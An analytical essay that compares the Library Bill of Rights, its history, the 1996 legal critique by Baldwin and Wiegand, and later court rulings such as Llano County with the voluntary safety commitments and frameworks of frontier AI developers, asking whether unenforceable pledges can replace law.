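# Can a voluntary statement of principles replace enforceable law? The Library Bill of Rights and the safety commitments of frontier AI developers

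## The library code and the AI commitments

The Library Bill of Rights is a short statement of what libraries in the United States should do for their users. The American Library Association, the country's main professional body for librarians, adopted it in 1939 and has amended it six times. Despite its name, it is not a law. Since 2023, the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence have signed a series of similar documents. These contain voluntary commitments, which are public promises about safety that no law required and that carry no penalty of their own if a company breaks them.

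### Where the library code came from

Forrest Spaulding, the director of the public library in Des Moines, Iowa, wrote the first version of the Library Bill of Rights in 1938. He had started out as a reporter. Around 1920 he ran libraries and museums in Peru while filing stories for the Associated Press, and got what he called a "bitter object lesson in censorship" there. The Des Moines library board adopted his text as a declaration that it would not give in to pressure to remove books. In 1940 Spaulding had to defend the library's copy of *Mein Kampf*. He said that some of Hitler's despotism might have been prevented if more people had read it. Chicago's public library had already adopted a policy on intellectual freedom in 1936, after Polish and Russian residents objected to what its foreign-language department was buying.

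The Association's governing Council adopted a version of Spaulding's text on June 19, 1939, with an introduction about growing intolerance and censorship in many parts of the world. This nearly reversed the Association's earlier position. *Clarifying Intellectual Freedom, Neutrality, and Professional Expertise to Better Defend Libraries* (Jaeger and Jennings-Roche, 2025) reports that most of the founders in 1876 thought the reading public incapable of choosing its own books. The Association and its state counterparts sent public libraries lists of titles to stock, and several of its early presidents were openly enthusiastic about keeping "immoral" or "false" books off the shelves. As late as 1928, the director of the St. Louis Public Library was still looking to "the far distant future" for a public intelligent enough to select its own reading. The 1939 text committed the profession to the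 view that readers should find a wide range of opinion in the library and judge it for themselves.

The American Library Association's *Library Bill of Rights* lists amendments in 1944, 1948, 1961, 1967, 1980 and 2019. The large 1948 revision strengthened the text against a new wave of censorship at the start of the McCarthy period, when newspapers attacked the code as leftist. It also explains why two sources give 1948 as the year of adoption, although the code had already been amended in 1944. These are the American Library Association's *B.2 Intellectual Freedom (Old Number 53)*, a chapter of its policy manual, and EBSCO's *Library Bill of Rights* (2024), an encyclopedia entry.

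In 1961 the Council added that nobody should be denied the use of a library because of race, religion, national origin or political views. Some communities closed their libraries rather than desegregate them. The 1967 revision cut the rhetoric and added age to the 1961 list. It also removed the phrase "of sound factual authority", which had qualified the protection for books and could have given censors an excuse. The Council reaffirmed the inclusion of "age" in 1996, after an association of library trustees raised the matter. The wording of the first six articles has not changed since 1980, and the seventh, on privacy, dates from January 2019.

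### What the articles ask for

Under Articles I and II, libraries should choose materials for everyone in the community they serve, and should not exclude a work because of its author's origin, background or views. They should offer all points of view on current and historical issues, and should not remove a book because of partisan or doctrinal disapproval. Under Articles III and IV, libraries should challenge censorship and cooperate with others who resist it.

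The remaining articles cover people's use of the library. Origin, age, background and views should not affect a person's right to use a library (Article V). A library that opens its exhibit space or meeting rooms to the public should do so on equitable terms, whatever the beliefs of those who request them (Article VI). Under Article VII, everyone has a right to privacy and confidentiality in their library use, and libraries should safeguard the data they hold about it.

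Nearly every sentence of the Library Bill of Rights uses the word "should". Only Articles V and VII mention a right that belongs to a person, although the document is called a bill of rights. The law professor Shirley Wiegand criticised this choice of language in 1996.

The code's seven articles fit on a single page and leave much open. The Council has filled some of the gaps with more than twenty "interpretations", policy statements that apply the code to particular practices. For example, the Association holds that a library may limit its meeting rooms to library business if the limit is clear and viewpoint-neutral. It also holds that filtering software that blocks constitutionally protected speech "violates the Library Bill of Rights". The wording resembles a statute's, but the Association imposes no sanction on a library that installs the software.

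Other questions stayed open for a long time. Jaeger and Jennings-Roche cite the library scholar Evelyn Geller, who observed in 1974 that the Association had never formally settled what "intellectual freedom" meant and hoped libraries would work it out locally. The Association extended the idea to children and young adults only in 1972.

### What the Association can and cannot do

The American Library Association is a membership body that writes policy, speaks for the profession, and runs an office that campaigns against the removal of books. It also accredits master's degrees in librarianship. Many employers ask for such a degree, so accreditation gives the association some influence over how people enter the field.

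The American Library Association does not license librarians. If a librarian takes a book off the shelf because a council member dislikes it, the Association cannot stop that librarian from practising, as a medical board can stop a doctor or a state bar can disbar a lawyer. States that require librarians to hold a certificate issue it themselves. The Association does not govern libraries either. Cities, counties, school districts and universities run them, usually through a board, and these bodies set the budget and hire the director. According to a University of Iowa textbook for students of librarianship, the profession regulates itself and librarians work out local norms with their cities and library boards, but professional documents do not have the same power as laws.

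So the code applies in a library only when someone there adopts it, as many have. Manatee County, Florida, includes the American Library Association's *Library Bill of Rights* among its library system's policies. Another local copy of the *Library Bill of Rights* (2019) is marked "Adopted as amended 04/10/2019", about ten weeks after the Council approved the privacy article, presumably to bring the local policy up to date. Adoption gives the text new standing in that library because it becomes the employer's own policy. But the library's board can amend or drop it at its next meeting, and the Association cannot prevent that.

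### Frontier developers and their pledges

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI do. Statutes define the term more narrowly, using measures such as the amount of computation used to train a model.

Several of these companies publish a safety framework, a document in which a developer says which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if a model has them. Typically, the developer names a capability, such as giving real help to someone trying to make a biological weapon or breaking into well-defended computer networks, and describes the level at which ordinary precautions would no longer be enough. It then tests its models, during training or before release, to see whether they have reached that level. If one has, the framework calls for tighter security around the model, stronger safeguards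 against misuse, or a delay until those are ready. Anthropic published the first prominent example in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within a year. Each company wrote its own framework and can revise it.

Companies also make joint pledges, usually at a government's invitation. Five of these matter most here.

- July 2023, the White House commitments: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI promised the Biden administration, among other things, to test their models before release and to share information about risks.
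- May 2024, the Seoul commitments: sixteen companies from North America, Europe, the Middle East and Asia promised, around a summit in South Korea, to publish safety frameworks.
- September 2026, the White House Joint Commitment: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed what Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, described as a four-point plan built on independent audits and internal controls.
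- November 2026, the Paris Call: governments and companies agreed, in the text published as the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), to cooperate on evaluating models and managing their risks.
- December 2026, the Dumfries House Principles: a British charity published a set of principles for AI that grew out of a meeting King Charles III had convened in September.

The September 2026 document goes by two names. Duball, an editor at a privacy professionals' association, used the White House's title, the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, a newsletter of the Center for AI Safety, called it "The White House Accord on Super Intelligence" and explained that "super intelligence" is President Donald Trump's preferred term for AI. The document is a page long, according to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns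 day of accelerating ambition*. Trump called it "morally binding" and likened it to a constitution. Duball reported that the White House announced no means of enforcing it. Two of the signatories, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, told reporters that it was a start.

The list of signers of the Paris Call changed after the ceremony. On November 9, the day of the ceremony, the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) listed six governments, ten companies and four civil-society groups, and left the statement open to new endorsements. A day later, the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) listed nine governments, adding Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, and nine companies, omitting the Japanese firm Sakana AI. The absences probably matter more. Stanciuc (2026), in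 *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, reported that the United States, China, Google and Meta had not signed, although the US Treasury Secretary took part in the discussion.

The Dumfries House Principles are the loosest of the five, and calling them a pledge is a slight stretch. The Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026) mentions contributors from Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon, among others, but does not present them as signatories, and the foundation says it does not aim to prescribe a regulatory system. The Associated Press counted ten principles in ABC News' *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles* (2026), including one that humans must always be in control of the technology.

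Anthropic and OpenAI signed all four of the earlier documents. Most other companies signed some but not others. Google and Meta signed in 2023, in 2024 and at the White House in 2026, but did not then sign in Paris. Microsoft signed in Paris in 2026 but not at the White House. A company that declines to sign such a pledge breaks no rule, just as a library board breaks none by not taking up the Association's code.

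### Rights, duties, remedies and aspirations

The rest of this report distinguishes between rights, duties, remedies and aspirations, terms with fairly exact meanings in law. A right is a claim that one party holds against another, and a duty is what the second party must therefore do or refrain from doing. A remedy is what someone can obtain when a duty goes unmet, such as a court order, compensation or a penalty against the offender. An aspiration is a statement of what a person or organization hopes or intends to do but cannot be forced to do.

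Suppose a rented flat has a broken boiler. The lease obliges the landlord to keep the heating working, so the landlord has a duty and the tenant has a matching right. If the landlord does nothing, the tenant can seek a remedy in court, such as an order to repair the boiler or the return of some of the rent. The landlord's website also states an aspiration to answer every repair request within a day. The landlord may well meet it, perhaps more reliably than the lease, and a prospective tenant might sensibly choose the flat because of it. But if the reply takes a week, the tenant will usually have no grounds to sue.

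The person who benefits from a duty is not always the one who enforces it. If the city has a heating code, a housing inspector can fine the landlord whether or not the tenant complains. A duty is enforceable if some court, regulator or disciplinary body can compel the landlord to meet it or punish a failure to do so. Whether a statement creates a duty or only expresses an aspiration need not depend on its wording. If the landlord copies the one-day promise from the website into the lease, in firm enough terms, the tenant gains a right to a reply within a day. Calling the website a "Tenants' Bill of Rights" would not by itself give the tenant anything to take to court.

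The library code and the AI pledges both began as voluntary promises without legal force. The American Library Association wrote its code for libraries that other people run, whereas the AI companies made pledges about products they control themselves. The companies are therefore better placed to keep their word than the Association was, but they also have more to gain commercially from breaking it. Can a public promise like this replace an enforceable law, and if not, what would have to be added to it before it could?

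## The 1996 critique of the Library Bill of Rights

On September 29, 1995, about 150 people came to the library school of the University of Wisconsin–Madison to hear a law professor criticise the Library Bill of Rights. Wayne Wiegand (1996) explained in *Introduction* that he had organized the symposium because he thought librarians preached the benefits of the code mostly to one another and seldom asked outsiders whether it was sound. He had once watched a prominent advocate of intellectual freedom give an eloquent speech about the code at a meeting of the American Library Association. Someone in the audience asked how a suburban library that had written the code into its collection policy should handle a challenge to the rap group 2 Live Crew. The speaker replied that the usual library reviewing journals did not cover the group's music, so the library had no obligation to stock "that crap".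 Most of the 200 or so people present appeared to agree.

Wayne Wiegand asked Gordon Baldwin to give the keynote and assess whether current law supported the principles in the code. Baldwin was a Madison law professor who specialized in the First Amendment, the part of the US Constitution that bars government from restricting speech. A panel of five received his draft in advance. Wiegand also sent it to the Association's Office for Intellectual Freedom with an invitation to write an epilogue, but got no answer. The journal *Library Trends* published the papers in its summer 1996 issue. One panelist, Shirley Wiegand, taught law at the University of Oklahoma and was married to Wayne Wiegand. In *Reality Bites* (1996), she turned Baldwin's list of legal defects into an argument about what a profession can promise.

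### Baldwin's legal objections

The keynote became the issue's lead article, Baldwin's *The Library Bill of Rights* (1996). Toni Samek, who had also been on the panel, later summarized the article's main points for library students in *Library Ethics, Rights, and Values*.

Baldwin attributed much of the trouble to ignoring the difference between government and private bodies. The First Amendment limits government, so it applies to a city library but not to a private college's library, which may refuse a book because of the opinions it expresses, or to a publisher who turns down a manuscript. The Association addressed its code to all libraries, public and private. Baldwin added that librarians cannot obtain what nobody has chosen to write or publish, so the market narrows the range of opinion on the shelves before any librarian makes a choice.

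The code also does not help a librarian in a dispute with an employer. Baldwin wrote that it "does not displace the lawful administrative authority" of the public body that makes library policy, so it does not protect an employee who defies that body's lawful order.

Baldwin also concluded that the code "promises more than the First Amendment guarantees". Age is the plainest example. Under the American Library Association's *Free access to libraries for minors*, an official interpretation of the code, even adults-only reading rooms and borrowing cards that reserve some materials for adults conflict with the code. Constitutional law has no such rule against treating children differently. It also allows self-censorship, so a librarian may lawfully decline to buy a book for fear of controversy.

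Vagueness also troubled him. Article II rules out "partisan or doctrinal disapproval" but not taste or relevance, and an outsider can rarely tell which one motivated a librarian. Samek (1996), in *The Library Bill of Rights in the 1960s*, quotes Baldwin's remark that "it isn't hard to dress decisions in nonpolitical terms", which is more or less what the speaker who would not stock 2 Live Crew had done.

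Baldwin wondered whether the Association had been wise to delete the phrase "sound factual authority" in 1967, since a standard of accuracy might have some value. He discussed a mushroom encyclopedia that listed a poisonous species as harmless; two women in California nearly died after eating the mushroom. Samek answered that, before the deletion, a Catholic librarian in Belleville, Illinois, had used the phrase to exclude a Protestant document.

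The complaints about excess and vagueness mostly apply to different articles. The rule on age is precise, and a librarian who knows the law can see at once that it goes further than the law requires. The rules on choosing books also exceed the law, but are worded so loosely that a selector can nearly always claim to have followed them.

### Whom the code is for

Shirley Wiegand accepted Baldwin's reading of the law but drew a different lesson from it. She wrote that the Constitution is "a floor, not a ceiling", so government may always give people more protection than the Constitution requires, but not less. She therefore did not fault the Association for going beyond what the law requires, but she objected to anyone presenting the result as a legal guarantee or as an accurate account of current law.

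She also pointed out that the US Bill of Rights is vague. Nobody can tell from the words alone what makes a search "unreasonable", but judges have spent two centuries interpreting them, and any lawyer can look up their decisions. The library code has only the Association's own interpretations, and she quoted an earlier writer's remark that it "is nobody's law". She therefore thought the Association needed to word it more carefully than a constitution.

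Wiegand then asked who the document was for. A bill of rights is normally meant to inform a group of people of their rights, so this one should be for library patrons. She asked whether patrons ever read it and whether they could enforce it. In her example, a patron wants the library to buy an expensive book or film about an obscure historical event, and the library refuses because the price is high and demand is low. Wiegand's answer to whether the patron could go to court to enforce Article II, which calls for all points of view, was "Probably not."

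Her other example is a writer whose article a magazine has rejected as "incendiary separatist tripe". Under Article III, libraries should challenge censorship, but the writer cannot make the library challenge the rejection, even if the article is excellent and the magazine turned it down solely for its content.

The patron's problem is partly the drafting. Article II has no rule about price, so nobody can say whether the library has broken the article. The rejected writer's problem is that Article III describes a mission for libraries in general and gives no individual a corresponding right. Better wording might help either of them, but they would still need a court that treated the code as law.

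If patrons are not the real audience, librarians presumably are. Wiegand thought the code could mislead them too. If a librarian relied on it to defend a child's right to borrow everything an adult can, the defense would fail.

### The display window in Mokena

Wiegand also cited a real case. In August 1994 Rose Beushausen, a resident of Mokena, Illinois, put up an exhibit about adoption rights in the public library's display window, with permission from the library's "window organizer". Adoption was a sore subject that summer because of a custody fight over a child the press called Baby Richard. Two courts had ruled against the birth father, calling him an unfit parent because he had shown too little interest in the boy during the child's first 30 days. On June 16 the state's supreme court sided with the father (Illinois Issues, 1995).

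The library director ordered the exhibit removed. Beushausen cited the Library Bill of Rights, whose Article VI covers exhibit space, and asked the Association for help. The Association appeared to agree that the exhibit should have stayed, but an official told her that it "has no authority over library administrations" and that her only recourse was to sue on constitutional grounds.

The complaint was as strong as any under the code was likely to be. An article fitted the facts, the complainant knew about it, and the organization that wrote it seemed to take her side, but she still got nothing. The lawsuit the official suggested would have rested on the First Amendment, so a judge would not have needed to consult the Library Bill of Rights. Wiegand took the story from a single report in the *Chicago Tribune*, but nobody disputes the relevant point, that the Association has no authority over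 libraries.

### How lawyers' rules acquire force

For contrast, Wiegand turned to her own profession, law. The American Bar Association, like the American Library Association, is a national body that writes rules for people it does not govern. Its Model Rules of Professional Conduct are not binding by themselves. Judges and lawyers in each state discuss and sometimes amend them before the state's supreme court adopts them as its own rules. The rules then apply to every lawyer practising in the state, because lawyers need a licence to practise there and the court decides who keeps one. Comments printed with the rules cover particular dilemmas but add no obligations. A lawyer who breaks a rule may receive a reprimand, pay a penalty or lose the licence, even if the conduct was otherwise legal.

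Wiegand looked up how often lawyers were disciplined in Wisconsin. In June 1995 alone, the state's supreme court suspended three lawyers, for sixty days, six months and eighteen months, because they had failed to act with reasonable diligence for their clients. In October it suspended another for nine months for the same reason. A year earlier it had revoked the licence of a lawyer who misappropriated clients' money, and ordered full repayment within sixty days.

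"Reasonable diligence" is no more precise than most of the library code, but the court could still enforce it because it had the authority to decide what the words meant in each case and to act on its decision. This suggests that the code's vagueness, a large part of Baldwin's critique, does less damage than the lack of anyone with the authority to interpret and enforce it.

The comparison with lawyers is weak in one respect, because lawyers largely control how diligently they work, while librarians often do not control what is on their shelves. Samek cites the librarian Richard Ellis, who said that librarians lack the "control over the environment of their practice" that doctors and lawyers have. In an example from Wiegand's own article, a mayor asked a librarian in 1992 to cancel the library's order for Madonna's book *Sex*, and the librarian complied, explaining, "He's the boss". If librarians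 had needed a licence, a disciplinary board could have punished the librarian but not the mayor. The licence might have given the librarian a solid reason to refuse, but it would also have left the employee to bear most of the consequences of the quarrel.

### Two documents instead of one

Wiegand proposed splitting the code in two. A true bill of rights would contain only what the First Amendment requires. Librarians would learn from it which conduct could lead to a lawsuit, and patrons would learn when a judge would step in on their behalf. Everything else would go into a statement of aspirations for librarians. The profession could use that statement to keep arguing for minors' access and against censorship, while admitting that the law might not support those positions. Private libraries could also use it as guidance.

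She suggested titles such as "Library Manifesto" and "Statement of Philosophy". She also thought the Association could build on its code of ethics, which the Council had revised in June 1995. She found the code's eight principles laudable but too general, and wanted commentary with realistic cases, like the comments lawyers have.

She thought a library could still enforce the aspirational document by making it part of a librarian's employment contract and dismissing anyone who broke it. The *Library collection development policy* (2024) of Menlo Park Library in California comes fairly close to this. It adopts the code "as official library policy", and it states that librarians "are obliged to oppose" anyone's efforts to abridge the public's right to read. Statements made under the state's Freedom to Read Act appear under a separate heading, so readers can tell the library's own promise from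 the state's requirements.

Wiegand conceded that enforcement through employers could never be uniform or national. She did not discuss a worse gap, which is that the employer is often the one who wants a book removed, and no employer is likely to dismiss a librarian for doing as it asked.

The legal document would also have needed constant updating. In March 1992 a federal appeals court upheld the rules that the public library in Morristown, New Jersey, had used to evict a homeless man whose habits and body odour annoyed other patrons. *Morristown ruling reversed* (Newsletter on Intellectual Freedom, 1992) reports that the three judges unanimously reversed a lower court. Anyone who had written a statement of patrons' legal rights between the two rulings would have had to rewrite it.

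The American Library Association kept a single document, and it reaffirmed the word "age" four months after the symposium. Baldwin and Wiegand both singled out the age rule as having no legal support.

### What the aspirations achieved

A promise that no court will enforce can still change what people do. Wayne Wiegand, though impatient with the profession, wrote that the Library Bill of Rights "has done much good" and that several of the historical articles in the issue supported this.

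Louise Robbins wrote one of them. Its abstract, reproduced in In the Library with the Lead Pipe's *The Fiske Report* (2010), describes how librarians responded to McCarthy-era pressures by becoming "champions of the cause" of intellectual freedom. In 1953 the Association issued *The Freedom to Read*, a further statement that built on the code. The Saturday Evening Post's *How Librarians Became American Free Speech Heroes* (2023) credits the meeting behind it with strengthening librarians' coalition against McCarthy and his followers. The change took a long time. In *Censorship and the American library* (1996), Robbins titled the chapter on 1939–48 "No Bark, Very Little Bite", and did not use the title "More than Lip Service" until the chapter on the 1960s.

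Samek describes a long quarrel over the code between David Berninghausen, a former chair of the Association's Intellectual Freedom Committee, and a group of activists. Berninghausen thought the code required neutrality on every issue outside libraries. The activists wanted the Association to take positions on race and war, and cited the same code in support. One of them, the Detroit library director Clara Jones, called it "the civil rights document of the profession". The quarrel is decent evidence that the code had influence, but it also supports Baldwin's complaint about multiple interpretations, because neither side could win by quoting the text.

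Between 1956 and 1958, a team led by the sociologist Marjorie Fiske held 204 interviews with librarians and school administrators in 26 Californian communities. In the Library with the Lead Pipe reports that close to half of the librarians expressed unequivocal support for the freedom to read. Yet nearly two-thirds of those with a say in choosing books described decisions not to buy a book because it or its author was controversial, and almost a fifth habitually avoided such material. In 82 percent of the circulating libraries, staff restricted access to some items, for example by keeping them under the front desk. Many interviewees did not expect their professional associations to back them in a local dispute. A historian of the American Library Association later wrote about violations of the code in those years that "the only force was moral force".

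Fiske's figures cannot show that the code failed, because she had no comparable group of librarians without one. Some of her results suggest that professional ideals helped. Librarians with professional training were less likely to be put off by controversy, although people who sought training may have been bolder to begin with. According to one reviewer of her book, librarians usually resisted strongly when outsiders actually tried to censor them.

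Long experience had the opposite effect from training, making veterans much more restrictive than newcomers. The reviewer Lester Asheim suggested that unsupportive communities and hostile supervisors might have worn the veterans down. If so, the ideals weakened where nobody supported them, roughly as one would expect from Wiegand's argument. The gap between principle and practice also lasted. A 1972 survey of public librarians in the Midwest reached much the same conclusion as Fiske, and a 2002 study of public high school libraries in Texas found signs of self-censorship in over 80 percent of them.

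This raises a doubt about Shirley Wiegand's remedy but does not refute her, since she wanted librarians to keep their aspirations. Jones also called the code a "rallying point for social action", and a "Statement of Philosophy" may not have rallied anyone. A voluntary text can also serve as a draft for later law, as the bar's model rules do and as the library code has since done in some states. A bolder text probably gives legislators more to adopt.

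Her charge of false representation is the weakest part of the article. One dictionary she quotes defines a bill of rights as a statement of rights "belonging to or sought by any group", and in that sense the title is accurate. Most of the document's articles say only what libraries "should" do, and the official who answered Beushausen was frank about its limits. Still, Beushausen did what the title invites people to do, and learned only afterwards that the document gave her no remedy. The name probably makes the code both more persuasive and more misleading for the same reason, and nobody has measured which effect is larger.

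### Six questions for any voluntary statement

Baldwin and Wiegand's objections can be summarized as six questions, which apply equally to a library association's code and an AI company's safety commitments.

1. **Who promises what to whom?** The Association made promises to library patrons that other organizations, the libraries, would have to keep.
2. **How precisely?** A librarian can tell when a rule about age has been broken. On the choice of books, almost any decision fits the text.
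3. **Who judges whether the promise has been kept?** Each library judges its own conduct. The Association can offer an opinion, as it did in Mokena.
4. **Who can change the text?** The Association's Council can, and patrons have no vote. According to the American Library Association's *ALA Intellectual Freedom Committee* (2025), the committee asked the Council in April 2025 to approve three interpretations of the code, one of them on restricted access to materials. A library that has adopted the code can also amend its own copy.
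5. **Who can complain?** Anyone can, but under the code nobody has to investigate or reply.
6. **What follows a breach?** Usually nothing beyond criticism, unless the library has made the code part of its employment terms and chooses to enforce them.

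## What courts and legislatures did with the library code

When Baldwin and Wiegand criticised the code in 1996, the Supreme Court had decided only one case about removing library books, and no majority of justices had agreed on the reasons. Courts have since decided several more such cases. Some legislatures have also written the code, or sentences very like it, into statutes.

### One Supreme Court case and no majority

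In the 1970s the school board of Island Trees, New York, removed nine books from its school libraries, including *Slaughterhouse-Five* and Richard Wright's *Black Boy*. The board called the books, among other things, "just plain filthy". Five students sued, and in *Board of Education v. Pico* (1982) the Supreme Court voted 5–4 to let their case go to trial.

Justice William Brennan wrote in the leading opinion that a school board has wide discretion over its libraries but may not remove books to keep students from ideas the board dislikes. Two justices joined his opinion in full. Harry Blackmun agreed that a board may not remove books for that reason, but he would not base the rule on a student's right to receive information. Byron White, who cast the fifth vote, said only that a trial should first establish why the board had acted. Four justices dissented, but William Rehnquist, joined by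 two of the others, "cheerfully" conceded that a board may not use its discretion in a narrowly partisan way.

So seven justices accepted some limit on motive, but no majority signed an opinion stating one. More than forty years later, Ross described the law as still "inchoate and confusing" in *Are “Book Bans” Unconstitutional?*, a 2024 essay on removals from school libraries.

### A county that dropped the code

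The library board in Loudoun County, Virginia, dropped the Library Bill of Rights and adopted a text that a board member had drafted instead, according to Sorensen's *Censorship and the Public Librarian*, which draws on press reports from 1995. The board's president considered the American Library Association more dangerous than the American Civil Liberties Union or Planned Parenthood.

In October 1997 the board ordered filtering software for every library computer, including those adults used. A local group, Mainstream Loudoun, sued. The case went to Leonie Brinkema, a federal judge who had trained as a librarian. In April 1998 she refused to dismiss it, relying partly on *Pico*. She compared the internet to a set of encyclopedias the library had already bought, and blocking a site to cutting out an entry.

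Brinkema struck the policy down that November. She treated the library as a limited public forum, a place the government has opened to the public for particular kinds of expression, here including receiving information. The board therefore needed a compelling reason to restrict material by its content, and had to use the least restrictive means. Its evidence of a problem was one complaint in Virginia and a few incidents elsewhere. The board had not tried privacy screens, or filters on the children's terminals alone. A private company chose which sites to block and kept its criteria secret.

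Dropping the code did not help the board in court, because the First Amendment applied to a public library with or without it. That supports Wiegand's distinction between what the Constitution requires and what the profession promises beyond that. But Brinkema did consider a voluntary statement when deciding what the board had opened the library for. The board's own resolution said that people should have access to all avenues of ideas. The resolution gave nobody a right to sue, but it helped the plaintiffs once they had a constitutional claim.

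### Filters and federal money

The Supreme Court soon undercut Brinkema's reasoning. The Children's Internet Protection Act of 2000 required libraries that received federal subsidies for internet access to install filters. The American Library Association, which holds that such filters violate its code, challenged the law and lost 6–3 in *United States v. American Library Association* (2003).

Rehnquist, by then chief justice, wrote for four justices. He said that a library doesn't provide internet terminals to create a public forum, just as it doesn't collect books to give authors a place to speak. He reasoned that libraries have to choose material and need broad discretion to do so. Anthony Kennedy and Stephen Breyer agreed only with the result, and stressed that an adult could ask the librarian to switch the filter off. Loudoun's policy might have failed even under their reasoning, since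 adults there had to apply in writing and explain why they wanted a site.

Rehnquist drew on the Library Bill of Rights to support a ruling against the Association, which had written it. He quoted Article I, which says that libraries should provide resources for the "interest, information, and enlightenment" of everyone they serve. He took this as a fair description of a library's mission and reasoned that a library needs wide discretion to carry it out.

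The filtering law also showed how effective a funding condition can be. Congress made filtering a condition of the subsidy, so a library that could do without the money could refuse. The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Libraries and Intellectual Freedom* counts 21 states with their own filtering laws for schools and libraries by the end of 2007.

### The removals in Llano County

Neither Supreme Court case settled whether users of an ordinary public library could challenge the removal of a book. A dispute in rural Llano County, Texas, which has about 21,000 people, raised that question directly.

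In *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, the patrons' request for a Supreme Court hearing, Chiarello, Leonida and colleagues (2025) say that the county's library had followed the Library Bill of Rights for decades. The policy they quote still protects books "of sound factual authority", a phrase the Association deleted in 1967, so the county had apparently adopted an early version of the code and never revised it.

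In 2021 a few residents complained about some humorous children's books on bodily functions, and then about books on race, sex and gender. The county judge (the head of county government in Texas) and a county commissioner told the library's director to pull books. The library removed 17 titles, including eight that the director had not read and that she removed within a week of receiving a list. She testified that she made the final decisions under the usual guidelines for weeding out worn, outdated or little-used books. The head librarian testified that most of the removals broke those guidelines.

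Another librarian, Barbara Baker, refused to take the books off the shelves at her branch and called the order censorship. The director later dismissed her for insubordination, among other reasons. Baker had done roughly what libraries are supposed to do under Article III of the code. As Baldwin had warned in 1996, the code did not protect an employee against the public body that ran the library.

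Seven patrons sued under the First Amendment. In March 2023 a trial judge found that the county had probably acted to keep people from views it disliked, and ordered it to put all 17 books back. In 2024 three judges of the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, reviewed the order. One would have returned all 17 books, one only eight, and the third none. The resulting order to return eight books stood until the full court agreed to rehear the case.

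### Ten votes and seven votes

The full court ruled for the county in *Little v. Llano County* on May 23, 2025. The lead opinion, by Duncan (2025), had two parts, and more judges joined one than the other.

The court decided, by 10 votes to 7, that patrons cannot use a right to receive information to challenge a library's choice of books. Earlier cases had stopped the government from coming between a willing speaker and a willing listener, but Duncan thought the Llano patrons wanted the government itself to supply the material. He argued that if they could sue over a removal, they could also sue over a failure to buy. He also doubted that judges could apply such a rule, citing the three-way split over the 17 books. The patrons' lawyer had said that a library could not remove a book for its racism even if a former Ku Klux Klan leader had written it, which Duncan thought absurd. He added that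 anyone who wanted one of the books could buy it or borrow it elsewhere.

Only seven of the ten judges in the majority joined the second part, so it is not binding precedent. Duncan argued there that a library's selection is government speech, which the Free Speech Clause does not restrict. He reasoned that a city expresses itself when it picks monuments for a park, even though private sculptors made them, and that a library likewise tells the public that the books it picks are worth reading. Reason (2025) predicted that the argument was likely to come up in other courts.

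Stephen Higginson, writing for the seven dissenters, said the patrons objected to the county removing books in order to suppress ideas. They were not demanding that it buy or keep any particular book. *Pico* had made the motive for a removal the central question. Many people cannot afford to buy each book they want to read. At the hearing, the county's lawyer was asked whether a library could remove every book about hunting. He said he believed it could under the Speech Clause, though he would not support it as policy.

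Duncan has the stronger argument about purchases. A library that refuses to buy a book out of hostility to its ideas keeps them from readers just as one that removes it does. The claim that judges cannot assess motives is much weaker. Courts assess motives whenever someone alleges racial discrimination in hiring or dismissal, and here the trial judge had emails and two days of testimony as evidence. If anything, the comparison with hiring suggests that courts could review both purchases and removals, though this would lead to much more litigation.

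The patrons had argued that libraries traditionally offer equal access to information. Duncan replied that this meant equal access to the library for all patrons, not that every idea belonged on the shelf. In a footnote, he cited the same sentence of Article I of the Library Bill of Rights that Rehnquist had quoted in 2003. He did not mention the next sentence, against excluding materials because of their creators' views, or Article II's rule against removals for "partisan or doctrinal disapproval".

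Duncan relied more on a handbook on weeding from the Association's publishing arm, which advises librarians to discard items that reflect stereotypes or do not reflect diversity and inclusion. He called this viewpoint discrimination and pointed out that the Association had told the court that weeding was viewpoint-neutral. His point is fair, and it supports part of the complaint about vagueness. Jaeger and Jennings-Roche observe that the Association and its member libraries have used intellectual freedom to defend both keeping racist material and not having it.

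The Supreme Court declined to hear the patrons' appeal on December 8, 2025, according to SCOTUSblog's *Little v. Llano County*. This left the lower court's ruling in place without endorsing it. The county's lawyer had asked the justices to wait until more appeals courts had considered the question, according to School Library Journal's *Supreme Court Will Not Hear Little v. Llano County*. The American Library Association warned in *Supreme Court refuses to hear Little v. Llano County* (2025) that the decision would significantly restrict the freedom to read in all three states.

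Patrons in those states who think Article II states their constitutional rights are now plainly mistaken, as Wiegand worried they would be. But since May 2025, the list of legal rights she proposed would have needed one version for Texas and another for places where courts still consider motive.

### Other appeals courts

The Eighth Circuit, which covers Iowa and six other states, had already rejected the government-speech argument in *Penguin Random House v. Robbins* (2024). Duncan refers to the decision by the name of a companion case, *GLBT Youth in Iowa Schools Task Force v. Reynolds*. Publishers, students and others had challenged an Iowa law that bars school libraries from stocking books that describe a sex act. FIRE, a free-speech group, reports in its guide *Libraries, bookstores, and free speech* that one district flagged 374 books for review because of the law.

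Iowa argued that the contents of a school library are the state's own speech. The court answered that a government speaking through such a mix of books would be "babbling prodigiously and incoherently". In the Texas case, Duncan later replied that the message is in the selection of books, not in the words of each one. The two courts disagree about who is speaking when a library chooses its books, although the Iowa case concerned schools and the Texas case a public library.

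The Iowa challengers still lost the appeal. The Eighth Circuit lifted the trial judge's order suspending the law because the judge had not properly weighed the law's lawful uses against its unlawful ones. K-12 Dive noted that the law could then take effect in schools. The court relied on constitutional doctrine and made no use of the Library Bill of Rights in its reasoning.

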